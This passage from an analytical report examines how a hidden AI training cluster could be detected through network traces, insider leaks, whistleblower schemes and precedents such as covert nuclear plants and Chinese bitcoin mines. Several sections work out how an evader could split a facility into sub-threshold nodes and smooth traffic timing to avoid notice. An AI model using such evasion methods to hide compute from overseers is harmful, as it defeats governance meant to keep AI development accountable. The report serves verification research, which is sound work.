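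Other results are more mixed. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) warns that few researchers have checked how such models perform after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Douillard and colleagues report that their low-communication version did worse than ordinary training even before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it scored lower than the ordinary model on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) and higher on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8).

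*DiLoCoX* (2025) describes training a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over links limited to 1 Gbit/s. That test ran for only 4,000 steps on a small collection of Wikipedia articles, too little to show how a full run would turn out. *Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day run on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. The run produced a model with 8.6 billion parameters, using about a twentieth of the computing that went into Covenant-72B.

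Splitting the work across sites also wastes some compute. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight lowers model quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. By the same rule, the factor for twenty sites is 1.8, so the reference facility split that way would do the work of about 56,000 accelerators in one place. The loss may be smaller in practice. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that these methods work better as models grow.

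### Records of the links

| Trace | Which sites leave it | When | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable trench | Remote sites; very large split runs | Construction | Highway authorities, landowners, contractors |
| Leased capacity | Serving; split training | Contract before opening, bills during operation | Telecoms carrier |
| Internet routing records | Serving | Operation | Network operators, public archives |
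| Volume and timing of traffic | Serving; split training | Operation | Carriers, signals intelligence agencies |
| Radio or satellite link | Sites without fibre | Masts and dishes at construction, signals during operation | Radio regulators, satellite firms, signals intelligence agencies |
| Couriers | Air-gapped sites | Operation | Staff, road observers, border officers |

A fibre trench is weak evidence of a secret AI facility, because most new factories also get a fibre connection. At Epoch AI's prices, a 20 km branch to the nearest cable would cost about $1.2 million, which is trivial for a site with $3.1 billion of equipment. Laying 120 fibre pairs to one building would be much stronger evidence.

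Leased capacity is a better sign if the sites exchange results at every step. A carrier that leases 1.6 Tbit/s to a supposed factory has good reason to doubt that it is one, though the customer could still be an ordinary cloud company. At 22 Mbit/s, the carrier would notice nothing. The average American home can download at 310 Mbit/s and upload at 57 Mbit/s, according to figures cited in Rahman's 2026 MIRI paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

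Rahman rates internet traffic monitoring as having very low effectiveness against both states and private groups. Encryption hides the content, and an operator can easily vary the volume and timing. That judgement is sound for small sites with compressed traffic, but it does not cover large sites that exchange terabits every second.

Timing could still link sites to one another. In a run like Covenant-72B, all the participants exchange data after the same 20 minutes of calculation. One site's bursts of traffic could be mistaken for backups, but an observer with records from several sites could look for bursts with matching timing. The newer Google method removes most of that pattern by sending a twenty-fourth of the model at every step, which makes the traffic nearly constant.

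### One large trace or many small ones

Rahman argues that a frontier-scale data centre is too large and uses too much power to hide, so a developer trying to avoid regulation might split it up. MIRI has proposed a treaty that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman built a simulator to estimate what an evader could train with groups of chips, or nodes, below that limit. It assumes 100 Mbit/s connections and up to two years of training.

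| Training compute, in operations | Nodes | Accelerators | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (estimate for GPT-4) | 101 | 1,616 | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 31,250 (older A100s) | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,296 | $3.8 billion |

The upper rows are better supported than the lower ones because Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extended the results to as many as 250 times that number.

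MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary published before the full paper, says that an illicit training network would need tens of thousands of nodes. Technicians would have to visit each node, and the owner could never be sure that no technician would report it. The full paper does not support that number. Its largest network has 4,706 nodes, and its text refers to hundreds or thousands. MIRI's proposed limit on memory per node would force some evaders to use about five times as many nodes, for example about 3,100 instead of 625. It would not affect the largest network, whose nodes already meet the limit.

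More nodes also need not mean more technicians. Divided into groups of 16 chips, the reference facility would have 6,250 nodes of two servers each. If each node needs four visits a year and a technician makes two visits a day on 225 working days, the network would need about 56 technicians, fewer than the 190 staff of the single site in the middle case. Installing the nodes would temporarily take more people. The number of outsiders involved would grow with the number of nodes, because each of the 6,250 premises would have a landlord, an electricity account and an internet contract.

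The stronger objection to thousands of nodes is that slow links leave most of the hardware idle. The smaller networks in the table run at about 40% of their chips' peak speed, as far as the published figures allow a calculation. The 10^26 network runs at under 3%. The same 75,000 accelerators could do nearly 40 times as much training in two years if they were in one building. An owner who can afford the reference facility would therefore have good reason to prefer a few dozen medium-sized sites, each drawing several megawatts.

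Reducing the traffic is similarly expensive. In Rahman's simulator, reaching 10^25 operations takes 16 nodes and $13 million of hardware at 1 Gbit/s, but 3,082 nodes and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s. An owner who wants less network traffic therefore has to buy many more chips, and chip sellers keep records of those purchases.

Whether splitting the facility into smaller sites helps the owner hide it depends on how much harder each one is to find. If a single large site had a 10% chance of being found each year, an invented figure, twenty smaller sites would carry the same overall risk of at least one discovery if each had a 0.53% chance. With 6,250 sites of one node each, the chance for each would have to be about one in 59,000. A node draws about 20 kW, as much as 19 American homes, so few searches based on power or heat would pick it out. A landlord or an electrician might notice it, though.

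Finding one node does not necessarily stop the run. Training with Google's method continues when a group of chips drops out, and the owner of two servers can claim they do something else. Network records become more useful once a node is found, because investigators know which connection to examine and can ask the carrier where its traffic went. Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected nodes at once, before the owner can react.

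How much investigators can learn about the other sites from one site depends on how they exchange data. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded their updates to storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company, and downloaded one another's from there. An investigator with legal access to Cloudflare's logs could have started with one participant and traced the others. If the sites used their own servers, investigators would need records from each carrier along the route.

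## How likely is it that someone who knows will talk?

Investigators have to find one hidden site before they can follow its network links, and someone who works there could tell them where it is. That person could also tell them what the building is for, which they often cannot work out from its network traffic and electricity use. The value of such sources depends on how often people disclose secrets of this kind, on purpose or by accident.

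### A formula for leaks

The best-known attempt to put a number on this comes from a study of conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long NASA could have hidden a faked moon landing. His formula for the chance that a secret is out by year t is:

L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year. One person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − p, and all N do with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person exposes the secret is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of exposure and uses an exponential to convert it into a chance over t years.

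He assumes that a single leak ends the secret and that people leak independently of one another. In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, he calls the process memoryless, meaning that a secret is no safer in its eleventh year than in its first. When p is small, the result is close to p × N × t, so ten people who know for a year are as risky as one person who knows for ten years.

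Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had left Black men with syphilis untreated long after penicillin became available. In 1998 Frederic Whitehurst exposed unscientific methods at the FBI's forensic laboratory.

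| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

To get these values, Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved the formula for p. For PRISM:

p = 1 − (1 − 0.693 / 6)^(1 / 30,000) = 4.1 in a million

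He then used the lowest of the three values for all his estimates, because it most favours the people keeping the secret.

### How far to trust four in a million

The 30,000 people in the PRISM row are the NSA's entire staff, and Grimes acknowledges that far fewer probably knew of the programme. He counted everyone so that p would be a lower limit. It would be ten times larger if 3,000 people knew and a hundred times larger if 300 did. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen replies in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that the size of an institution has little to do with how many of its employees could discover a particular secret.

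Hagen also points out a bias in the opposite direction. Grimes could study only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the rest. If most programmes like PRISM stay hidden, the true p is lower than the exposed cases suggest. Grimes accepts this possibility but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. No data exist to settle this, so four in a million is not a firm lower limit.

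The three cases also differ greatly. The Tuskegee doctors published their results in medical journals, so the study was barely a secret, while Snowden took great personal risks to reveal PRISM. Hagen reports a further objection from another philosopher, M Dentith, that none of the three people who spoke out had taken part in the wrongdoing. Hagen thinks this matters less than it seems, because all three worked inside the institutions concerned. For a hidden cluster, N should therefore include people who could find out, such as a payroll clerk, as well as those the owner has told.

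In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip pointed out that Grimes had used a changing rate of exposure in a formula that is valid only for a constant one. Some of his curves therefore showed the chance of past exposure falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes acknowledged the error in *Correction* (2016) and replaced the equation. The error affects only groups whose size changes, so the formula above still holds for a group of constant size.

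Another commenter in the same discussion objected that nobody could derive a general value of p from three cases when one gives a value more than 50 times the others. The journal's editor answered that three estimates were better than none. Both are right, so it makes sense to calculate with a wide range of values.

### Builders and operators

About 4,000 people would work on building the reference facility at some point, roughly three times the peak construction workforce. The high estimate for operating staff is close to 300. The table gives the chance of exposure for different groups, using Grimes's value of p and values ten and a hundred times larger.

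| Who knows the secret | For how long | p = 4.1 in a million | p ten times larger | p a hundred times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 builders | 2 years | 3.2% | 26% | 80% |
| 4,000 builders | 7 years | 11% | 65% | over 99% |
| 300 operators | 5 years | 0.6% | 6% | 44% |
| 40 builders | 2 years | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |

If everyone knows, the builders are about five times as likely as the operators to expose the site, even though they are there for less time. The two-year figure also understates the risk to the owner, because builders still remember what they saw after they leave. If they could still talk during the five years of operation, their chance of exposing the site would rise from 3.2% to 11%.

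The operators become the greater risk if they know the purpose of the site and most of the builders do not. If only 40 builders know, such as the site managers and chief engineers, the operators are about 19 times as likely to expose it. The two groups are equally likely to expose it when about 750 builders know, or 19% of the total. If the builders who know are counted as a risk for all seven years, that number falls to about 215.

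It is hard to say how many builders would know that they were working on a secret AI facility. An electrician who has worked on other data centres would recognise the switchgear and the rows of racks, but the owner could say that the building belonged to a bank, and the electrician would have no reason to suspect a secret. The operators are harder to mislead because they see which chips are in the servers and how the cluster uses them.

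Researchers who use the cluster remotely also know that it exists, though perhaps not where it is. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Adding 500 researchers to the 300 operators would raise the five-year chance of exposure from 0.6% to 1.6%. The number of researchers could be much smaller, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce it. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model.

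At Grimes's rate, 300 people could keep the secret for about 42 years before the chance of exposure reached 5%. At a hundred times that rate, it would take about five months. So an investigator cannot use the formula to judge whether to expect a leak. It is more useful for comparing groups such as builders and operators, because the ratio between their chances of exposure stays roughly the same until p becomes very large.

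The secret also doesn't have to last as long as the site does. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady, who argues that a conspiracy can succeed if it stays hidden just long enough to achieve its purpose. A training run lasts months, so a leak in the fourth year could come long after the model was finished. Even at ten times Grimes's rate, the chance that an operator exposes the site in its first year is 1.2%.

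### Exposure without a whistleblower

Grimes counts only leaks by people who share the secret, not discovery by outsiders. Foreign intelligence agencies would target a government's cluster, and they can recruit a member of staff, intercept messages or break into computers. Someone they recruit may report privately for years, so a p based on public scandals does not measure this risk. If an agency had a 1% chance each year of recruiting an insider (an invented figure), its chance over five years would be 4.9%, eight times the chance, at Grimes's rate, that one of the 300 operators exposes the site. Staff may also defect and take documents with them.

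Suppliers' employees, such as coolant technicians and chip brokers, may each know only part of the secret, but investigators who can question several of them may be able to piece it together. Unusual hiding places involve more of these people. Baker and colleagues note that few companies have ever built a data centre under water, so an owner who wanted one would probably have to hire one of those companies.

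The Greenbrier bunker shows how long a small staff can keep a secret. Around 1960 the US government built a shelter for Congress under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia, while the hotel added a new wing above it. For three decades about a dozen people maintained the shelter under the name of a cover company, Forsythe Associates, and repaired the hotel's televisions as part of the disguise. In May 1992 the journalist Ted Gup described the bunker in the Washington Post, and the government soon gave it up. Gup quoted a man who had hauled concrete to the site and worked out for himself that it wasn't an ordinary hotel wing.

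Grimes's method gives very different values of p for the Greenbrier, depending on who counts as knowing. If only the dozen staff knew, p is about 1,900 in a million. If 1,000 people knew, including builders, hotel employees and officials, p is 23 in a million. The figure of 1,000 is invented. The staff also had little reason to object to a shelter for their own legislature, whereas the people who spoke out in Grimes's three cases thought that something was wrong. Technicians at a secret AI cluster might likewise see their work as ordinary national defence and feel no need to report it.

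A leaked document can expose many sites at once. In October 2018 WikiLeaks published an internal Amazon list, dated late 2015, with the addresses of more than 100 data centres in nine countries. At one of them, according to the document, Amazon used the name of an invented company on badges and in letters to the building's manager. These were ordinary commercial sites that landlords and power companies knew about, so the leak is weak evidence about how well a state could protect a hidden cluster. But it shows that someone could expose a site without ever having been there. If the reference facility were split into twenty sites, an accountant with a list of the rents would know of them all, even if each technician knew of only one.

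### Rewards, interviews and asylum

Several proposals for AI agreements include measures to make insiders more likely to talk. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests anonymous reporting channels, legal protection and payment for verified information. The payments would be modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports. After three people reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, the bank paid $415 million to settle the case and they received $83 million.

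Fines paid by offenders fund that system. A government caught with a hidden cluster is unlikely to pay a fine, so other governments would have to fund the reward. Scher and colleagues suggest payment only as an option, because states might see it as "paying citizens to defect".

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on protecting people who report violations. The protection covers employees, contractors, suppliers, public officials and their families. The treaty would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stops them from reporting a violation, and require member states to offer them asylum and safe travel. They point out that the nuclear safeguards system has no explicit protection of this kind. Asylum does have precedents in American law, though. A 1949 law allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up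 to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists.

Interviews can reveal a violation even if nobody wants to report one. Baker and colleagues expect that colluding employees would struggle to lie convincingly, and inspectors could look for inconsistencies between their accounts. They also propose confidentially showing employees some of what their employer has declared, so that the employees can recognise false statements. Regular in-person meetings would make it harder for the employer to cut off employees' contact with inspectors.

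But inspectors can only interview people they know about, and the technicians at an undeclared site are not on any list. The draft treaty partly deals with this by having the United States and China interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to follow. If dozens of them moved to vaguely described jobs at the same time, investigators would have reason to ask why. This would not work for guards or electricians, who could have come from any industry.

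All these methods are weaker in a closed state, where the government controls the press and can watch its citizens closely. Baker and colleagues warn that a government could use only a small group of vetted and monitored people, and Wasil and colleagues warn that it could physically stop them from contacting inspectors. Asylum helps only those who can get out or send a message. Grimes's three cases, the Greenbrier and the Amazon list all come from the United States, where newspapers can print such stories, so p could be much lower elsewhere. But p is not zero in closed states, since defectors and exile groups have helped to expose nuclear sites there. Researchers who attend conferences abroad and employees of foreign suppliers are easier to reach than staff who live on site.

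An insider's report also has to lead to action. Hagen notes that people often disbelieve or ignore confessions, and rewards would attract false reports as well as true ones. A report that names a building is easier to check, because investigators can compare it with satellite images, electricity records and deliveries. Under the draft treaty, a government must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal demand, but the treaty's Executive Council must agree unanimously to make that demand. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, though the other could still watch the reported site by satellite.

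## How were earlier hidden sites found?

Insiders have exposed several secret nuclear plants over the past 40 years. Others became known through satellite images, a war or disclosure by their owners. Those plants and illegal bitcoin mines are the closest public precedents for a hidden AI cluster.

Most of the nuclear cases involve uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium enriched to about 90% is suitable for a bomb. Most enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin a uranium gas at high speed and are linked in groups called cascades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the plants that governments declare and investigates signs of undeclared ones.

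### Seven nuclear sites

The date found is when outsiders first linked the site to nuclear work, as far as the public record shows.

| Site | Construction began | Operation began | Found | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, Iraq | Second half of the 1980s | 1990 | 1991 | A defector and inspectors, after the Gulf War |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | 2003 (tests), 2007 (main plant) | August 2002 | An exile opposition group |
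| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | Never | 2007 | Photographs taken inside the building |
| Kangson, North Korea | 2001 | 2003 at the earliest | 2010 by US intelligence, 2018 by the public | Not public for 2010; a leaked name and satellite images in 2018 |
| Fordow, Iran | Between 2002 and 2007 (disputed) | December 2011 | By September 2009 | Western intelligence services |
| Yongbyon, North Korea, first enrichment hall | 2009 | 2010 | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visitors |
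| Yongbyon, second enrichment plant | December 2024 | 2026 | June 2025 | Satellite images of a building site that resembled Kangson |

Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, used calutrons, which separate isotopes with large magnets and need far more electricity than centrifuges. Western analysts did not recognise the plant before the Gulf War of 1991. David Kay, who led nuclear inspections in Iraq after the war, wrote that the plant had no fence of its own because it lay inside a larger military zone, and no visible power supply because its 150 MW substation stood several kilometres away. The reference facility would need about as much power, so Tarmiya resembles an AI cluster more than the other nuclear sites do. But Iraq had started up only a small part of the plant when the war began, so nobody could observe it at full load. After the war a defector described the calutrons to American officials,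 and in June 1991 Kay's team photographed Iraqi lorries carrying the equipment away.

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. American researchers used satellite images to identify it as an enrichment plant that December. The main underground plant started enriching uranium in 2007. Journalists have reported that an intelligence service may have given the exiles their information, so the group may not have been the original source.

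Iran's Fordow enrichment plant lies under a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA that it had not decided to build there until 2007, but the agency had satellite images that indicated work between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The American, British and French leaders disclosed the plant in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the IAEA that it was building a new one. Fordow first enriched uranium more than two years later.

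Al Kibar was a reactor in the Syrian desert. American officials said in April 2008 that their analysts had noticed the building in satellite images in 2005 but could not tell what it was for. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside it, reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer, that showed parts of a reactor. Israel bombed the building that September.

North Korea itself revealed the first enrichment hall at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. The IAEA had monitored the shut-down fuel fabrication plant that later housed the hall, according to Heinonen's *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (2020). Inspectors left the country in April 2009. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed the hall to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in the United States. He saw 2,000 centrifuges, though he told an audience the following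 year that he had expected a few dozen, according to The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018). North Korea had equipped the hall within 19 months of the inspectors' departure, at the most closely watched nuclear site in the country. The work took place in an existing building, so little of it was visible to satellites. An AI cluster in a converted warehouse could be hidden in the same way, though it would also need a large new power supply and cooling equipment.

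### Finding Kangson

Kangson, beside the town of Chollima a few kilometres outside Pyongyang, was farmland in May 2001. *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020), an article in 38 North, an American publication about North Korea, follows the construction through satellite images. By April 2002 workers had started on the foundations of a large main building and had put up four blocks of flats beside it. The main building looked complete from outside in January 2003.

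An American intelligence source told The Diplomat that the United States noticed the construction at Kangson in 2007 and first suspected a nuclear role in 2010. The main building was already four years old in 2007, so the source may have meant later additions, or analysts may have gone back over old images. In either case, American intelligence took at least three years after noticing the site to suspect what it was for.

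The United States had known since 2002 that North Korea was secretly pursuing enrichment. The Diplomat infers that this knowledge came from North Korea's attempts to import centrifuge parts, since nobody had yet linked the Kangson plant to the programme. If so, these attempts revealed the programme about eight years before anyone identified the plant. A chip broker's records could likewise identify a buyer but not the location of its facility.

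In May 2018 the Washington Post reported a secret North Korean enrichment site "believed to be called Kangsong", citing the physicist David Albright, who relied partly on defectors' testimony. The Middlebury Institute says its researchers began their search after that article. Their leader, Jeffrey Lewis, knew that Kangson was an old name for Chollima and that American intelligence often names North Korean sites after nearby towns. He ruled out the large facilities in the area until one remained. On 13 July an American government source confirmed to The Diplomat that it was the site American intelligence agencies called Kangson.

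Some of the information was unreliable. The Institute for Science and International Security (2018), Albright's research group, complained that a later Post article wrongly described the plant as underground and left out the intelligence agencies' doubts. Anyone relying on that article would have searched for an underground site, but Kangson is a building of about 5,500 square metres, one kilometre from a main road between Pyongyang and the coast.

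Lewis's team relied on several signs when they chose this building over its neighbours:

- **Heat.** In eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, the main roof was free of snow while nearby roofs were white.
- **Vehicles.** Images from recent years showed regular visits by lorries and other large vehicles, and the main building had an opening big enough for lorries to drive in.
- **Housing.** Blocks of flats of up to seven storeys stood inside the wall, while most homes outside were simple houses.
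- **Security and status.** A wall a kilometre long surrounded the site. It had a monument of the kind that often marks a leader's visit, yet state media had never shown one there, although they had covered visits to the other large facilities nearby.

Lewis told The Diplomat that the site had several signs consistent with an enrichment plant and no obvious inconsistencies, but that the team could not say whether it was one.

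The leaked name probably mattered more than all the operational signs together, because it narrowed the search to one town, where weak evidence could be useful. Suppose, as an invented example, that the signs are five times as common at enrichment plants as at other large North Korean factories. If one of 20 large buildings around Chollima is the plant, seeing the signs at one of them raises the probability that it is the plant from 5% to 21%. In a search of 10,000 buildings across the country, the same signs would raise it only from 0.01% to 0.05%.

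### A rival reading of the same signs

Some specialists were unconvinced. 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) argued within weeks that the location and other circumstances pointed to a different use. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, made the most detailed case against the identification in December 2020, in the 38 North article that traces the construction. He thought Kangson probably made centrifuge parts.

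| Sign | Lewis's team, 2018 | Heinonen, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the main hall | Large enough for centrifuge cascades | Large enough, but its height and roof windows suit a machine workshop |
| Snow-free roof | Equipment inside gives off heat all year | Some kind of activity inside |
| Lorries | Could carry uranium in and waste out | No reports of the cylinders that carry uranium |
| Wall | A high-security area | Similar to North Korean arms factories, with less protection than Yongbyon |
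| Monuments | Probable visit by a leader | Common at North Korean factories and institutes |

Heinonen gave more weight to what was missing. Centrifuge halls need steady temperatures, and the plants at Yongbyon and at Kahuta in Pakistan had visible air-conditioning units, while Kangson appeared to have none. He also saw no workshops for maintaining centrifuges or facilities for decontaminating broken ones. Early images suggested that the main building had a heavy upper floor. Centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads too heavy for an upper storey, and it would be unusual to put them below a floor that might collapse in an earthquake.

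His alternative, a centrifuge factory, was plausible because every enrichment programme needs one. He estimated that 5–10% of centrifuges need replacing each year, so Yongbyon alone would need about 200 new ones annually at the lower rate. The factory would be heated, guarded and visited by lorries, like an enrichment plant.

The lack of cylinder sightings was weaker evidence than it seems. Heinonen calculated that a plant of Kangson's size would move 40 to 60 cylinders a year, and a United Nations panel reported that governments watching the site had seen none. If lorries made 60 visits a year and each stayed for an hour during a 12-hour working day, a single daytime image would have a 1.4% chance of showing one. An observer would need about 50 images for an even chance. Heinonen replied that governments presumably watched more continuously than commercial satellites do. But the lorries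 could have unloaded inside the building, through the opening that The Diplomat described.

Snow is also harder to interpret than the eight images suggest. One bare roof among snow-covered ones usually means warmth inside, because many North Korean buildings have little or no heating, according to 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Center* (2022). But good insulation or extreme cold can keep snow on the roof of a working plant. Sun can also clear a light snowfall, so the bare roofs of the known centrifuge halls at Yongbyon in December 2018 did not show whether the halls were running (38 North, *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facilities*, 2019).

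Where snow melts on a roof may be more informative than whether it melts. Heinonen told Voice of America (2022) that a plant's control room and the stations that feed and withdraw the uranium gas should be heated only while the plant runs. That test works at Yongbyon because analysts know the layout. At Kangson, snow on the roof had already partly melted in January 2003. Lewis thought that enrichment might have started by then, but Heinonen noted that builders were still working inside, and heating a building site would also melt the snow.

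Wollo-ri, another suspected North Korean nuclear site, shows how little the other signs prove on their own. *Wollo-ri Nuclear Facility*, a post on the nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk, says the site has little security and no housing. State media reported two visits by leaders. American intelligence reportedly believes the site helps make warheads, but a search for walls, flats and unreported visits would have missed it.

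### What North Korea's photographs added

On 13 September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, among rows of centrifuges at an unnamed plant. NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) placed the plant at Kangson the same day, drawing on work by Lewis's colleagues. According to Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site* (2024), Lewis made the match by comparing the columns and internal walls in the photographs with satellite images from 2002, when the building was under construction and had no roof. This comparison provided the strongest public evidence of what Kangson does.

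Heinonen still disagreed. He told Radio Free Asia that the annex North Korea had added in 2024 had partitions suited to offices and storage, and that Kim had probably visited a third, unknown plant. The IAEA had also been cautious. Its *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), published a few weeks before the photographs, said only that Kangson shared infrastructure characteristics with the Yongbyon plant and showed signs of continuing activity. That November, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the photographs were consistent with the main building and annex at Kangson, which he called an undeclared enrichment facility.

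Later evidence has strengthened that judgement. The IAEA's August 2026 report, described in The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, found signs that the Kangson annex had been enriching uranium since January. It also weakens one of Heinonen's main arguments, because it says the new plant at Yongbyon has centrifuges on both its lower and upper floors. North Korean engineers evidently accept the arrangement he thought unlikely at Kangson. He had based his expectations on plants in other countries and Yongbyon's older halls. An observer who rules out an AI cluster because a site lacks the cooling equipment usual elsewhere could make the same mistake.

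Some doubt remains because no inspector has entered Kangson and the North Korean government chose what the photographs show. But the photographs fit the building's structure closely enough that an enrichment plant is by far the best explanation.

The photographs also let analysts check earlier estimates of the plant's size. In 2018 an American intelligence source told The Diplomat that Kangson produced twice as much as Yongbyon, while Lewis estimated from its floor area that it produced 20% more. In *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, Lewis and Lair (2025) used the photographs to estimate that Kangson's main hall held 3,936 centrifuges, enough to produce 73 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. Yongbyon's two halls could make 86 kg a year in 2018. On those figures Kangson produced about 15% less than Yongbyon, and the intelligence source overstated the ratio between the two plants by more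 than a factor of two.

VERTIC, a British group that studies how to verify treaties, also counted the centrifuges, using 3D models of the halls and repeated reflections in the photographs, according to Straight Arrow's *Analysts uncovered North Korea's largest nuclear expansion yet*. It counted about 10,500 in four halls at Kangson and Yongbyon, close to the 10,496 in Lewis and Lair's figures for those halls. But VERTIC's estimate of the country's total output is about a third higher than the total implied by Lewis and Lair's figures, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026), probably because VERTIC assumes that each machine does more.

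Defectors were right that Kangson was an enrichment site but probably wrong about its history. Daily NK's *Kangson conundrum* reports that a defector group in South Korea claimed, years before the photographs, that North Korea had secretly moved enrichment equipment there from Yongbyon. But Kangson's main building was complete about seven years before the first Yongbyon hall. The article also identifies Kangson as the site of Kim's visit because leaders supposedly avoid Yongbyon for fear of radiation. But Kim visited another centrifuge hall in January 2025, and The Korea Daily's *South Korea assesses North Korea's newly unveiled HEU facility as Yongbyon* (2025) reports that officials in Seoul thought it was at Yongbyon.

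### From 17 years to six months

Once analysts knew what Kangson looked like during construction, they recognised the next plant much sooner. CSIS (2025), a research institute in Washington, dates the start of a new building at Yongbyon to mid-December 2024. By 9 June 2025 the IAEA had told its board that the building's dimensions and features were similar to Kangson's. Lewis and Lair, who had also been watching the site, measured the building's central hall at about 95 m by 24 m. Its length is close to that of the older halls at Yongbyon and the halls at Kahuta, whose former director supplied North Korea with centrifuge technology.

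CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) showed that the building had generators, fuel tanks and cooling units by April 2026. Kim visited a newly commissioned plant that June, and the IAEA found its interior consistent with the new building, according to Davenport's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (2026). So outsiders suspected this plant's purpose about a year before it opened. Unlike with Kangson, analysts had a known design to compare it with, and it was inside a complex that they already photographed often.

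Smaller additions can go up within weeks. At the original Yongbyon plant, workers started an extension in mid-September 2026 and finished its exterior by late October, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Someone who checked the site every two months could have missed the construction and seen only a larger building.

Operational signs have been more useful for checking whether a known facility is running. The IAEA report of August 2024 describes a new reactor at Yongbyon, designed to produce about 100 MW of heat, not far below the reference facility's 130 MW. From October 2023 the agency saw a strong, almost continuous flow of water from the reactor's cooling system. In cold weather that December, ice melted in the river and steam rose from the outflow, and the agency concluded that the reactor had started a chain reaction.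 It then tracked shutdowns by watching the flow. By November 2026 the agency's head could say that the reactor had been running since April, according to Arab News' *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

This is good evidence that 100 MW of heat is hard to hide when it goes into a river at a place people already watch. It is weaker evidence that a cluster would be hard to hide if it released its heat to the air, or if nobody had a reason to photograph it.

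### Hidden bitcoin mines

Bitcoin mines resemble AI clusters more than nuclear plants do, because they are buildings full of computers. Mining machines compete to solve a numerical puzzle for new coins. This takes very little data, so a mine leaves a smaller network trace than an AI service.

China was the centre of the industry until its government ordered a crackdown in May 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, publishes estimates of each country's share of world mining. Its data come from mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and can see their members' internet addresses.

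| Month | China's estimated share of world bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| June 2021 | 34% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

A fifth of the world's mining machines could hardly have left China in June and returned in September. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped and had hidden their location behind foreign internet addresses until they felt safer. If so, the reading of zero was false because the method relied on location data that miners could disguise. The later figures are also uncertain, because the pools that supplied data handled only a little over a third of world mining.

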